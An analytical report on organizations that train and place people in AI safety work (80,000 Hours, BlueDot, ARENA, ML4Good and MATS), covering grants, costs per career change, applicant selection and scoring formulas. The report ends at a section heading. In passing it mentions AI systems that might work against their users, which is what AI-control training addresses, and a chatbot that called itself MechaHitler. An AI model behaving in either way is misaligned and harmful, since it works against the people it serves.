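A reader who wants personal help can apply for a call with an adviser, who talks through the reader's plans and doubts, recommends next steps and makes introductions. Calls have become much harder to get. There was about one call for every three applications in 2020 and one for every seven in 2024, when there were 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls. Advisees rated the calls about 6 out of 7 for usefulness in both years.

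Readers and advisees can then look for work on the job board, which published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024. Some employers also ask 80,000 Hours to find candidates. Its headhunters search a database of people whose careers they know something about and send the hiring manager a list of names, but they don't pitch the job to candidates or assess them.

80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021 because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It started again in 2023, partly because it now thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive soon, which favors programs that produce results quickly. By mid-2025 it had done 491 searches and knew of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. It may learn of more such hires later, but staff said in 2026 that roughly half the people hired for the roles they searched for had never been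 in the database.

Language models cut the staff time for a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. Even so, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the headhunters went back to focusing on searches by people with AI assistance at the end of 2025, because they thought a few excellent lists for the best employers were more valuable than many merely good ones.

### The grants

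The first grant, in 2017, was for new staff, higher salaries and more marketing, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Open Philanthropy was careful at first not to become too large a donor. It expected its 2018 grant to be no bigger than what 80,000 Hours had raised from everyone else the year before. These are the grants that Open Philanthropy lists on its website:

| Date | General support | Marketing |
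|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,125,000 | |
| February 2018 | $510,000 | |
| February 2019 | $4,795,803 | |
| 2020 | $3,457,284 | |
| May 2022 | $1,250,000 | |
| June 2022 | | $3,000,000 |
| January 2023 | $1,200,000 | |
| April 2023 | | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 (£4,408,000) | $5,575,238 | |
| October 2023 | $4,250,000 | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | $6,600,000 | |
| February 2025 | | $2,700,000 |
| Total | $28,763,325 | $10,592,000 |

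The 2020 figure is uncertain, since Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* gives it as $2,893,125. The list also ends before the most recent support, which came from Coefficient Giving in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*.

Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours from 2017 to October 2024 total $36.7 million. 80,000 Hours' income for 2017 to 2024 was $52.5 million, based on the yearly figures in its *Financial accounts*, so about 70 percent of its money came from Open Philanthropy. The share is approximate because a grant's date isn't always the year the money arrived. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, has given between £1 million and £2 million in total.

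The early limit had ended long before 2023. That year, Open Philanthropy covered 80 percent of the general budget that 80,000 Hours was raising money for, and paid for marketing separately. According to 80,000 Hours, it also covered 80 percent of the next year's request, though the organization said it hoped to get a larger share from other donors. A dominant funder makes that harder. One reader of the 2023 appeal asked why anyone else should give if Open Philanthropy would keep the organization running anyway. Staff answered that it depended on whether the reader thought the problems 80,000 Hours worked on were the most pressing ones.

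### What a changed career costs

80,000 Hours has long counted "plan changes". A plan change is a major decision to pursue a higher-impact path, such as going to graduate school or taking a particular job, that the person says they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2022 it had tracked 604, and it guessed the real number was closer to 2,000 because it hears about only some of them.

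"Might not have" covers a lot of ground. It includes people who would never have thought of the new career and people who would very probably have chosen it a few months later. The cost of changing a career therefore depends heavily on how much of each change the advice deserves credit for. 80,000 Hours spent $18.8 million from 2012 to 2022. Dividing this by the number of plan changes, and then by the share of credit, gives the cost of one career that the advice fully changed:

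| Share credited to 80,000 Hours | Using 604 tracked changes | Using 2,000 estimated changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $31,000 | $9,400 |
| 50% | $62,000 | $19,000 |
| 20% | $155,000 | $47,000 |
| 10% | $311,000 | $94,000 |

80,000 Hours estimates that an average plan change is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world. If so, the advice was a bargain in most of the table, and only the bottom left corner looks doubtful. The costs shown are probably a little too high, because much of the spending came in 2021 and 2022, and people tend to change plans one to four years after they first engage. But the 604 changes cover every kind of problem, so the cost per relevant change would be higher for a funder that cared only about AI.

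A funder also can't use the average to predict what the next grant will buy. 80,000 Hours spent $19.4 million in 2023 and 2024, more than in the previous eleven years. That spending would need to produce about 625 more tracked plan changes to keep the average at $31,000. From 2022 to 2024, podcast listening grew by more than a third, but the number of advising calls fell. In their full review of 2021 and 2022, the staff had already guessed that impact per staff member was falling. They pointed out to a questioner that a bigger team can still do more good in total, but they couldn't share most of the data behind their estimates because it contained personal details.

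A count of plan changes also depends on someone's judgment of which careers are good. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted holding up Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example of one of its highly rated career paths.

### From counting people to weighing them

Open Philanthropy's career weights dealt with part of this problem, and 80,000 Hours did well in the weighted results for 2020. Open Philanthropy later told 80,000 Hours that its work had helped a similar proportion of respondents to the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours also does well in open surveys of effective altruists. In 2024, 59 percent said it had been important in getting them involved, more than said so of any other influence.

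A former donor thought results like these measured the wrong thing. He and his wife had been among the organization's largest donors from 2014 to 2018. He wrote that nobody disputed its influence on effective altruism, but that influence isn't the same as impact. By then he doubted that its extra spending was doing any good.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Its newsletter subscribers more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, and the campaigns generally met or beat expectations. But in spring 2025, the team looked at who the marketing was bringing in and concluded that the ads weren't attracting especially promising people cheaply enough, a problem that subscriber growth alone didn't reveal. The team planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Open Philanthropy had made its latest marketing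 grant, for $2.7 million, a few months earlier.

Employers are in some ways a better source of evidence than advisees, since they have less reason to be polite. When 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board, it learned of about 181 more people who had found positions through it. Among the 45 organizations whose answers it could use, the board had supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It was also sending more weak applicants than the year before. The survey doesn't show how many of those candidates would have found the vacancies on the employers' own websites.

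### The decision to focus on AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Bowerman had become chief executive the year before. The organization thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people who entered the field soon would have a better chance of shaping the laws and norms for AGI, because governments hadn't yet settled them, and that it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well while also covering everything else.

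80,000 Hours had ranked AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. Its podcast and website had to change more. The organization said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism movement. It kept its old articles online but might not promote them. Its job board still listed roles outside AI, but held them to a higher standard. Work on other dangers still fit the new focus if it would help AI go better, as some work on engineered pandemics does.

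Many people who worked on other causes were unhappy. One commenter would have preferred a new organization for AI, with at least a small version of the old one keeping the 80,000 Hours name, because a smaller project would struggle to replace its search rankings, reputation and thirteen years of refinement. The commenter also argued that if advanced AI really was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they accepted that forecast. Someone else objected that the organization had not held a public consultation first.

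A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website for AI and might still create one. But the existing site didn't convey how urgent they thought the problem was, and they wanted to be honest about it. They conceded that the narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, which could even reduce their impact on AI.

The honesty argument is a good one, because an adviser who thinks one problem matters far more than the rest misleads people by presenting them all as equally important. Being open about its focus also helps answer the complaint about student groups that steer members toward an answer they haven't announced. But nothing in the name 80,000 Hours suggests AI, and someone who arrives wanting to work on malaria will find mostly older material. 80,000 Hours (2026) still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it no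 longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. That fairly describes how it chooses its focus, but it doesn't much help the person interested in malaria. The announcement recommended Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers.

### Did the funder ask for it?

There is no public sign that Open Philanthropy asked for the change. The announcement doesn't mention any such request. The October 2024 grant was for general support, and a grant made a month before the announcement was to expand the reach of the website, newsletter and advice service, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*. Neither grant's description mentions AI. Staff have said that 80,000 Hours was interested in longtermism for several years before Open Philanthropy first gave it money.

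But a funder can influence a decision without asking for anything. The team that provided most of 80,000 Hours' income was moving toward AI. Some donors had also asked whether 80,000 Hours was a good way to support AI safety, and its fundraising page had a section answering them. Moving away from AI would probably have put far more of the budget at risk than moving toward it. Most likely, the staff reached their own conclusion and their main funder made it easy to act on.

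### More video, few advisers

The biggest change since then has been in video. 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. Its first long video runs 34 minutes and covers AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It had 5.1 million views by the time of that year's review. A second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, passed three million. By mid-2025 people had spent more than twice as many hours on the organization's content as in all of 2024, mostly because of video.

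The team hopes the videos will cause career changes, raise the standing of certain ideas and move people to act. It hadn't decided how to measure any of this when the 2025 review came out. Advertising by 80,000 Hours gives a reason for caution, because the ads reached a large audience with fewer promising candidates than the marketing team had hoped. Someone who chooses to watch half an hour about AI risk is probably more interested than someone who clicks an ad, but view counts don't measure how many viewers would ever apply for a job.

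80,000 Hours had grown to 50 staff by early 2026. Seventeen of them worked on the podcast, videos and website, and twelve on advising, headhunting and the job board. Only four were advisers, and together they planned to hold about 300 calls a quarter. A chatbot now helps advisees prepare for their calls. The organization counts language models among its target audience because many people now ask them career questions. In 2026 it published a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House, adding two chapters on AI.

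### Jobs at OpenAI

The job board had caused an argument before the change of strategy. In the July 2024 forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of manipulation, recklessness and neglect of serious safety work. Raemon thought effective altruist organizations shouldn't give such a company free resources, and would have removed Anthropic's jobs too, though with less confidence.

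The manager of the job board agreed with a good deal of this, and had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritize preventing a catastrophe. After critical news stories the month before, the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. But the manager wouldn't remove those, because listings were meant to show people where they could work on an important problem or build the skills to do so, not to endorse employers. Some listings were for jobs at organizations whose missions the manager disagreed with.

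Several readers answered that it looked like an endorsement whatever the manager intended. One, who recruits people into AI safety, considered telling recruits not to trust 80,000 Hours until the board carried warnings. Another proposed separating the employers that 80,000 Hours endorses from those that only have useful jobs. Others doubted that the board could tell which jobs were really about safety, since a company can call almost any role "alignment science". The manager didn't expect the descriptions to be outright lies, but accepted that safety work might blend into product work and that the standards for some listings might need to be stricter.

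The critics were right that a listing on the board looks like a recommendation. 80,000 Hours describes the board as a curated list of impactful jobs, and people use it because they trust the organization's judgment. A warning beside each OpenAI vacancy would have addressed much of the complaint while keeping the jobs listed. 80,000 Hours did have an article on the risks of working at AI companies, but one critic pointed out that readers had to dig into it to find any reservations about OpenAI.

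Some people think nobody worried about AI should work at these companies at all, and a warning would not have satisfied them. When an earlier critic found lobbying and engineering support roles on the job board, staff replied that a job at an AI company could be the best step for some readers even if it had nothing to do with safety. When 80,000 Hours became independent in April 2025, it split into a charity and a separate nonprofit company, because British charity regulators might not consider advice about jobs at for-profit companies clearly charitable.

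## Teaching beginners: online courses and engineering bootcamps

Most people who decide to pursue a career in AI safety can't do the work yet. They have to learn why training might give an AI system aims its developers never intended, what researchers have proposed to do about it, and where those proposals fall short. That knowledge is a reasonable start for many policy jobs, but anyone who wants to run experiments must also be able to write and debug the code that trains a neural network, which takes a lot of practice.

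Open Philanthropy has funded training for beginners mainly through BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), an engineering bootcamp in London. Ideas are fairly cheap to teach because people can read at home and discuss the reading online, so one course can take hundreds of them. People learn engineering faster with an expert in the room, and the training is hard to fit around a job. BlueDot's alignment course cost about £440 a student in 2022. Judging by its grants, ARENA's cost per student appears to be closer to £10,000.

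### A week of each

BlueDot's students read the week's material in their own time and do an exercise. Then they meet online in a small group, where a facilitator leads activities based on the reading. Later they do a project of their own.

ARENA's participants work full-time for four or five weeks at LISA, the shared office for safety researchers. Each day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through programming exercises in pairs and ask a teaching assistant for help over Slack when they get stuck. Some evenings a researcher gives a talk. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their comments on their partners to assign new pairs.

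The first week, which ARENA (2025) describes as an optional review, covers the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants build a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replicate published findings about what happens inside one. They spend the third on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and the fourth on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or bad behavior. The last week is for a project and career advice. Speakers in 2026 included Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research.

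This schedule rules out many people with jobs or children. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a 14-week part-time program designed for people who can't put their careers on hold or leave their families for months, as its paper *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* explains.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy has supported BlueDot since June 2022. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records £300,000 in June 2023, and Good Ventures lists another £1,220,321 the month after. A grant of £3,867,018 over two years, about $5 million, followed in August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The funder changed the amount in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* now lists $2,468,511. The next grant was $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. It may have replaced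 the second year of the 2024 grant, which would explain why that grant shrank by half.

ARENA's listed grants total about $1.5 million, compared with $30 million for BlueDot. The largest is £845,790 (about $1 million), from January 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* gives this figure, reproduces the funder's description, and notes that the amount was new as of May 2025. Longterm Wiki also lists £245,895 for July 2024 and $98,186 for November 2023.

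The £10,000 per participant is an inference from the largest of these grants. ARENA counted its seventh course, in early 2026, as part of its "2025 grant period", which presumably also included the fifth and sixth. The three courses had 84 participants in total. If the January 2025 grant paid for all three courses and nobody else contributed, each place cost £10,069.

### The 2022 alignment course

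BlueDot's alignment course is AGI Safety Fundamentals, which five people named in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. Two organizers at EA Cambridge ran the 2022 version, using a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places.

In January 2024, BlueDot surveyed the 342 alumni of its 2022 course and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety work. Judging from their applications, 18 of them, or 5 percent, had been working on AI safety when they were accepted. *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that 123 were working on it more or less full-time by the time of the survey. The report gives this as 37 percent, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36.

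That makes 105 new entrants. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had been planning a different career or had no plan. Staff compared what these 20 had written in January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course, though by the end of the write-up this claim covers all 20.

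At £440 each, 342 places cost about £150,000. The cost per person depends on whom the course gets credit for:

| Credited to the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Every new entrant | 105 | £1,433 |
| Those who hadn't planned to enter | 20 | £7,524 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,680 |

The first row is clearly too high, since most of the 105 were already heading into the field. But the 20 is uncertain too. The people who ran the course decided who counted toward it, and nobody followed up the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. Someone who applies to a course on AI alignment is at least curious about the subject, whatever they write under career plans. ChatGPT also came out later in 2022, and it might have drawn some of the 20 into the field without BlueDot.

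The course also deserves some credit for the other 85. Some told BlueDot that it had helped them find a suitable role sooner. If, for illustration, each of the 85 started three months early, the course would have added about 21 years of work. If that had been its only effect, each added year would have cost about £7,100. Some of the 85 might also have given up on changing careers without the course, since many people who want to change careers never do.

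A more basic problem is that the 342 counts offers. In 2022 BlueDot didn't reliably know who came to the sessions or did the reading. Facilitators could report attendance on a form but mostly didn't. So the 123 may include people who now work in AI safety but dropped out of the course after a week or two, and they can hardly be counted as successes for it.

Even so, the course looks cheap. The highest cost in the table is less than $18,000 per full-time job, while 80,000 Hours spent about $31,000 for each plan change it had tracked by 2022. A full-time job is also better evidence than a change of plan.

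### Can BlueDot do it again at fifty times the budget?

By 2024 BlueDot had rebuilt much of the course. The 2022 curriculum had been a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended discussion questions. Staff now revised it using students' ratings of each reading, and they broke up groups with poor attendance so that the remaining students would have engaged partners. They had also stopped recruiting facilitators through last-minute messages to friends and now hired teaching fellows, who each lead five to ten courses and have to run a mock discussion before being hired.

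Software took over most of the administration. In 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and another spent three months working full-time on logistics. Logistics later took about a fifth of one person's time. These changes make it easier to run many more courses, and probably better ones. They don't show that later students were as likely to enter the field as those of 2022. BlueDot's newer claim that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months is too vague to establish this.

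The 20 credited entrants of 2022 cost about $9,750 each. To match that price, the latest grant of $25.6 million would have to bring in about 2,600 people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. That is more than twice the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025. The field could hardly employ that many more, so each additional entrant will almost certainly cost more than in 2022.

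The grant could still be worthwhile, since 171 additional people would justify the money at the 2020 survey's figure of $150,000 each. But the survey's advisers applied that figure to people they had chosen themselves. An ordinary graduate of an open online course may be worth much less, or may still need £10,000 of training in London.

### What five weeks in London add

BlueDot offered places to three-quarters of its applicants in 2022, while ARENA selected 35 of 571 applicants for its eighth course, in May and June 2026, after a coding test and interviews. Twenty-seven came and 26 finished, 12 of whom had a doctorate or were working on one. Because the skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for capabilities work, it also selects people who seem likely to go into safety, and advertises mainly where they look, such as the 80,000 Hours job board.

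The participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after, and estimated how many weeks they would have needed to learn each week's material alone:

| Subject | Before | After | Weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

These are self-ratings, and ARENA doesn't test anyone at the end. In the last column, participants estimate that they learned in four weeks what would otherwise have taken 9.6, a saving of 5.6 weeks. If that were the entire benefit, each week saved would cost about £1,800, roughly what a good engineer earns in a week.

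One participant thought that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" and that speed was irrelevant. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. For people like them, the alternative to ARENA is never learning the material, which makes five weeks in London look much more worthwhile.

The evaluations week is harder to defend on either ground. Participants could have learned the material alone in little more than a week. They found its exercises less polished than the others and wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good. Only one of the 26 chose it as their favorite part. An online course might teach this material nearly as well. The case for in-person teaching with many teaching assistants is strongest for reinforcement learning, which people found hardest to learn alone, although some found the lectures rushed.

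Then there is the question of jobs. On the last day of the eighth course, the 26 participants were in these positions:

- Six had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months.
- Six were in the middle of a hiring process.
- Eight were applying for jobs, and five planned to.
- One planned to work in a neighboring field, between AI safety and biosecurity.

ARENA called this "an exceptional return". But all six people with jobs had their offers before the course began, and eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships. So far, ARENA can fairly claim only two hiring processes that came about because participants were at LISA. That isn't a bad result for the last day of a five-week course, and alumni of earlier courses have become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, or started organizations. ARENA lists these destinations without reporting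 how many alumni reached them or how many would have done so anyway.

One place at ARENA costs more than BlueDot spent in 2022 for each of its 20 credited entrants, so ARENA's cost per entrant would be higher even if every participant owed their career to it. The case for ARENA therefore depends on how much more its participants can do. The two programs are also partly complementary, since someone who discovers the field through BlueDot may need ARENA before a research organization will consider them.

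Some of ARENA's value may have little to do with teaching. Participants rated being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. ARENA accepts that some people's confidence might fall, and would count that as equally useful. Those people would learn in five weeks what they might otherwise learn after a year in the wrong job.

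The material also goes out of date quickly. ARENA recently added exercises on AI control, which means using an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users. Lessons on working with AI coding agents were among the 2026 participants' most frequent requests. One participant wondered whether the course should spend less time on interpretability now that employers' priorities are shifting.

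### ML4Good and the people who didn't reply

ML4Good also teaches full-time and in person, but its free residential camps last eight days, much less time than ARENA, and take about 20 people each. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and offers one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy (ML4Good, 2026). Participants in its 2025 Singapore camp had to read three chapters of a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, before they arrived, according to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good — AI Safety Bootcamps* lists a £114,504 grant to the program in January 2025.

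ML4Good wrote an impact assessment for a funding application and published it in 2026, after an outside evaluator complained that AI safety programs reveal too little about their results. The assessment is in some ways more careful than what BlueDot and ARENA have published. ML4Good reported the response rate to its alumni survey and chose its measures of success before sending the survey out, so it couldn't pick whichever answers looked best. It also published a cost per outcome that includes overheads such as staff time as well as the direct costs of a camp.

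It also tried to adjust for alumni who didn't reply, since people with a new job in AI safety are probably more willing to answer a survey about it than people who went back to their old one. Suppose a hypothetical program spends £200,000 on 100 people, and 60 reply, of whom 24 work in AI safety. If the other 40 have done equally well, the program has produced 40 such careers at £5,000 each. If none of them works in AI safety, it has produced 24 at £8,333 each. If they have done half as well, it has produced 32 at £6,250 each. The adjustment requires a guess about how the people who didn't reply differ, so a high response rate is more useful than a sophisticated correction. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to its surveys before they attend, which should raise its response rate.

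An average cost also gives every career equal weight. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good expects that the best three people in a camp of 15 will often achieve more than the other 12 combined. If so, a camp that found one exceptional person could have the same cost per outcome as a camp that found none.

No adjustment of this kind can show what alumni would have done without the camp. ML4Good had no comparison group and hadn't followed up with rejected applicants, but it plans to try this with its next cohort.

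## Running a mentored research fellowship: MATS

ARENA teaches people to reproduce existing experiments. Choosing a good research question is harder to teach, and most researchers learned it by working under someone who had done it before. A mentored research fellowship gives beginners that experience without a doctoral program. MATS, one of the largest such fellowships in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort.

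MATS started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). Open Philanthropy first funded it in November 2021, granting $195,000 for a two-month program in which students would research alignment under a mentor. Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who had run hackathons and summer research programs for SERI, organized it. In summer 2022, the program opened applications to everyone and accepted a third of applicants.

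MATS originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. By spring 2024, the program had run five times, with 213 fellows in total. It became an independent charity that year; until then, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had been its legal sponsor, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Ryan Kidd is its co-executive director.

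### The grants

Open Philanthropy usually divided a cohort's money between two or three organizations. For the third cohort, BERI got $2,047,268, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,538,000 for the same cohort. It also funded Conjecture, an AI company, to provide office space for an extension in London.

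| Cohort | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (early 2022) | $195,000 to BERI | $195,000 |
| 2 (summer 2022) | $1,008,127 to BERI; $457,380 to Conjecture | $1,465,507 |
| 3 (winter 2022–23) | $2,047,268 to BERI; $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support; $245,000 to Conjecture | $3,830,268 |
| 4 (summer 2023) | $428,942 to BERI; $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support | $1,669,782 |
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | $2,641,368 to BERI; $732,631 to AI Safety Support | $3,373,999 |
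| 6 and 7 (2024–25) | $3,382,029 and $660,000 to MATS; $2,381,609 and $709,567 to AI Safety Support | $7,133,205 |
| Two years from 2025 | $23,648,000 to MATS | $23,648,000 |

Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* dates the smaller Conjecture grant to April 2023, so it was most likely for the third cohort.

Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for MATS includes two amounts that should be added together, rather than one correcting the other. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* gives a total of $2,381,609, and Open Philanthropy describes another $3,382,029 in nearly the same words. The two amounts went to different recipients and came from different program areas. MATS reports receiving all of the larger sum, as $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 that November. Open Philanthropy had also split its funding for the fourth and fifth cohorts, between BERI and AI Safety Support.

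The 2025 figure comes from a grants aggregator, but MATS's accounts support it. In July 2025 MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving, $20 less than half that figure.

These grants add up to $41.3 million. The real total may be nearly $50 million, because in 2025 MATS also received $8.2 million from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving that doesn't match any grant in the table. Those two funders together supplied about 96 percent of the cash MATS took in that year. The other donors included BERI ($450,000), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000) and the Cooperative AI Foundation ($68,294). AI companies have also given MATS free use of their models, most recently $120,000 worth of ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI in 2026.

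Open Philanthropy spent $10.5 million on the first five cohorts, or about $49,000 per fellow. That is nearly four times the estimated cost of a place at ARENA, and it doesn't include money from other donors.

### Choosing mentors

MATS staff aren't experts in every kind of safety research, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". They choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects.

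For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. To find advisers to rate the applications, MATS listed about 100 candidates and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The median application was rated by four advisers. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7 out of 10, then added some researchers rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly in case the advisers shared a bias. MATS also used the ratings to help decide how many fellows each mentor could have.

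Choosing mentors probably gives MATS more influence over what the field works on than anything else it does. In that round, the advisers' ratings led MATS to accept a relatively low share of the applicants who worked on interpretability, and a relatively high share of those who worked on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. Selection has since become stricter. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026.

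One reader of MATS's description of the process asked for the advisers' names, saying that nobody could judge the process without them. The request is reasonable, especially because some of the advisers worked for grantmakers. If any worked for MATS's main funder, that funder would be helping to choose the research as well as paying for it.

Another critic, a safety researcher, complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problem and replaced them with people working on easier, useless problems. Kidd answered that the complaint referred to two mentors, both of whom did important research. He called the decision tough and said expert advisers and feedback from past fellows had informed it. The critic considered MATS the most impressively run organization they had encountered, but thought deferring to a committee was no excuse for poor research priorities.

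### Choosing fellows

Mentors make the final choice of fellows because they know what their projects need and will supervise the people they pick. Their preferences also differ, and a single committee would have to compromise between them. In 2026, interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on math and research skills, while mentors working on control and oversight preferred software engineers with good soft skills.

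Until 2025 each stream reviewed its own applicants, so applying to several meant a lot of writing. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant describes answering questions for 13 mentors, which led to three interviews. They then accepted an offer from a different mentor, whose questions they hadn't had time to answer.

MATS added some central review for cohort 9 and made it the main filter for cohort 10, in summer 2026. The results are unusually well documented, because somebody with access to the application data of five cohorts carried out 31 separate analyses of them, collected in MATS (2026). MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these numbers for cohort 10:

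| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage, applying to particular streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or other serious look from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The overview says about 600 people reached the last stage. That may refer only to the empirical track, where 638 did.

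The analysis is unsigned and dated May 10, 2026. Its working notes mention a "CLAUDE.md" file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent leave instructions for it, so an AI agent probably wrote much of the text. The commentary doesn't always match the tables. According to the commentary, for instance, applicants in the top tenth by score had a 60 to 70 percent chance of making a stream's list. But only 28.7 percent of the top fifth made one, so at most about 57 percent of the top tenth could have. The numbers below come from the tables, which are more trustworthy.

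### The formula

Three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers research based on experiments. Language models graded their materials, and a formula combined the grades into a single score from 0 to 4:

*score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

*technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × math*

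Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it comes from a distant one.

Dana is an invented applicant, a physicist who has done good research in an adjacent area. She gets 3 for research skills, which the relevance multiplier cuts to 2.55. She gets 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering and 4 for math, so her technical execution is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7. With 3 for soft skills, her score is 1.275 + 0.945 + 0.45 = 2.67. She would have scored 2.90 if her research had been directly relevant and 2.30 if it had been distant. For someone with Dana's research skills, relevance can therefore change the score by 0.60, as much as going from the worst mark for soft skills to the best.

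The weights were a judgment call. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* instead calculated which weights would best predict whether a stream ranked someone. They would change Dana's position relative to another invented applicant, Eli, who is identical except that he is better at machine learning engineering and worse at math:

| Part | MATS's weight | Fitted weight | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
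| Research skills × relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 | 2 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 | 3 | 3 |
| Math | 0.070 | 0.234 | 4 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score with MATS's weights** | | | **2.67** | **2.88** |
| **Score with fitted weights** | | | **2.98** | **2.51** |

Eli scores higher under the formula MATS used, but Dana scores much higher under the one with fitted weights. The fitted weights suggest that small differences in score mean little, but they don't prove that MATS should switch formulas. They come from data on 480 people, only 65 of whom were ranked by any stream, and they predict whom mentors wanted, not necessarily who would do good research.

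AUC measures how well the score predicts mentors' choices. It is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the whole empirical pool, but this makes the score look better than it is, because MATS had used the score to decide whose applications the mentors would see. Among people who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.68, so the ranked applicant had the higher score in about two-thirds of pairs.

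Weighting all five parts equally would have worked just as well as using MATS's weights. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that no other single piece of information improved the prediction much. The first part of a test of research taste helped most, adding about 0.05.

### The coding test, and what applications leave out

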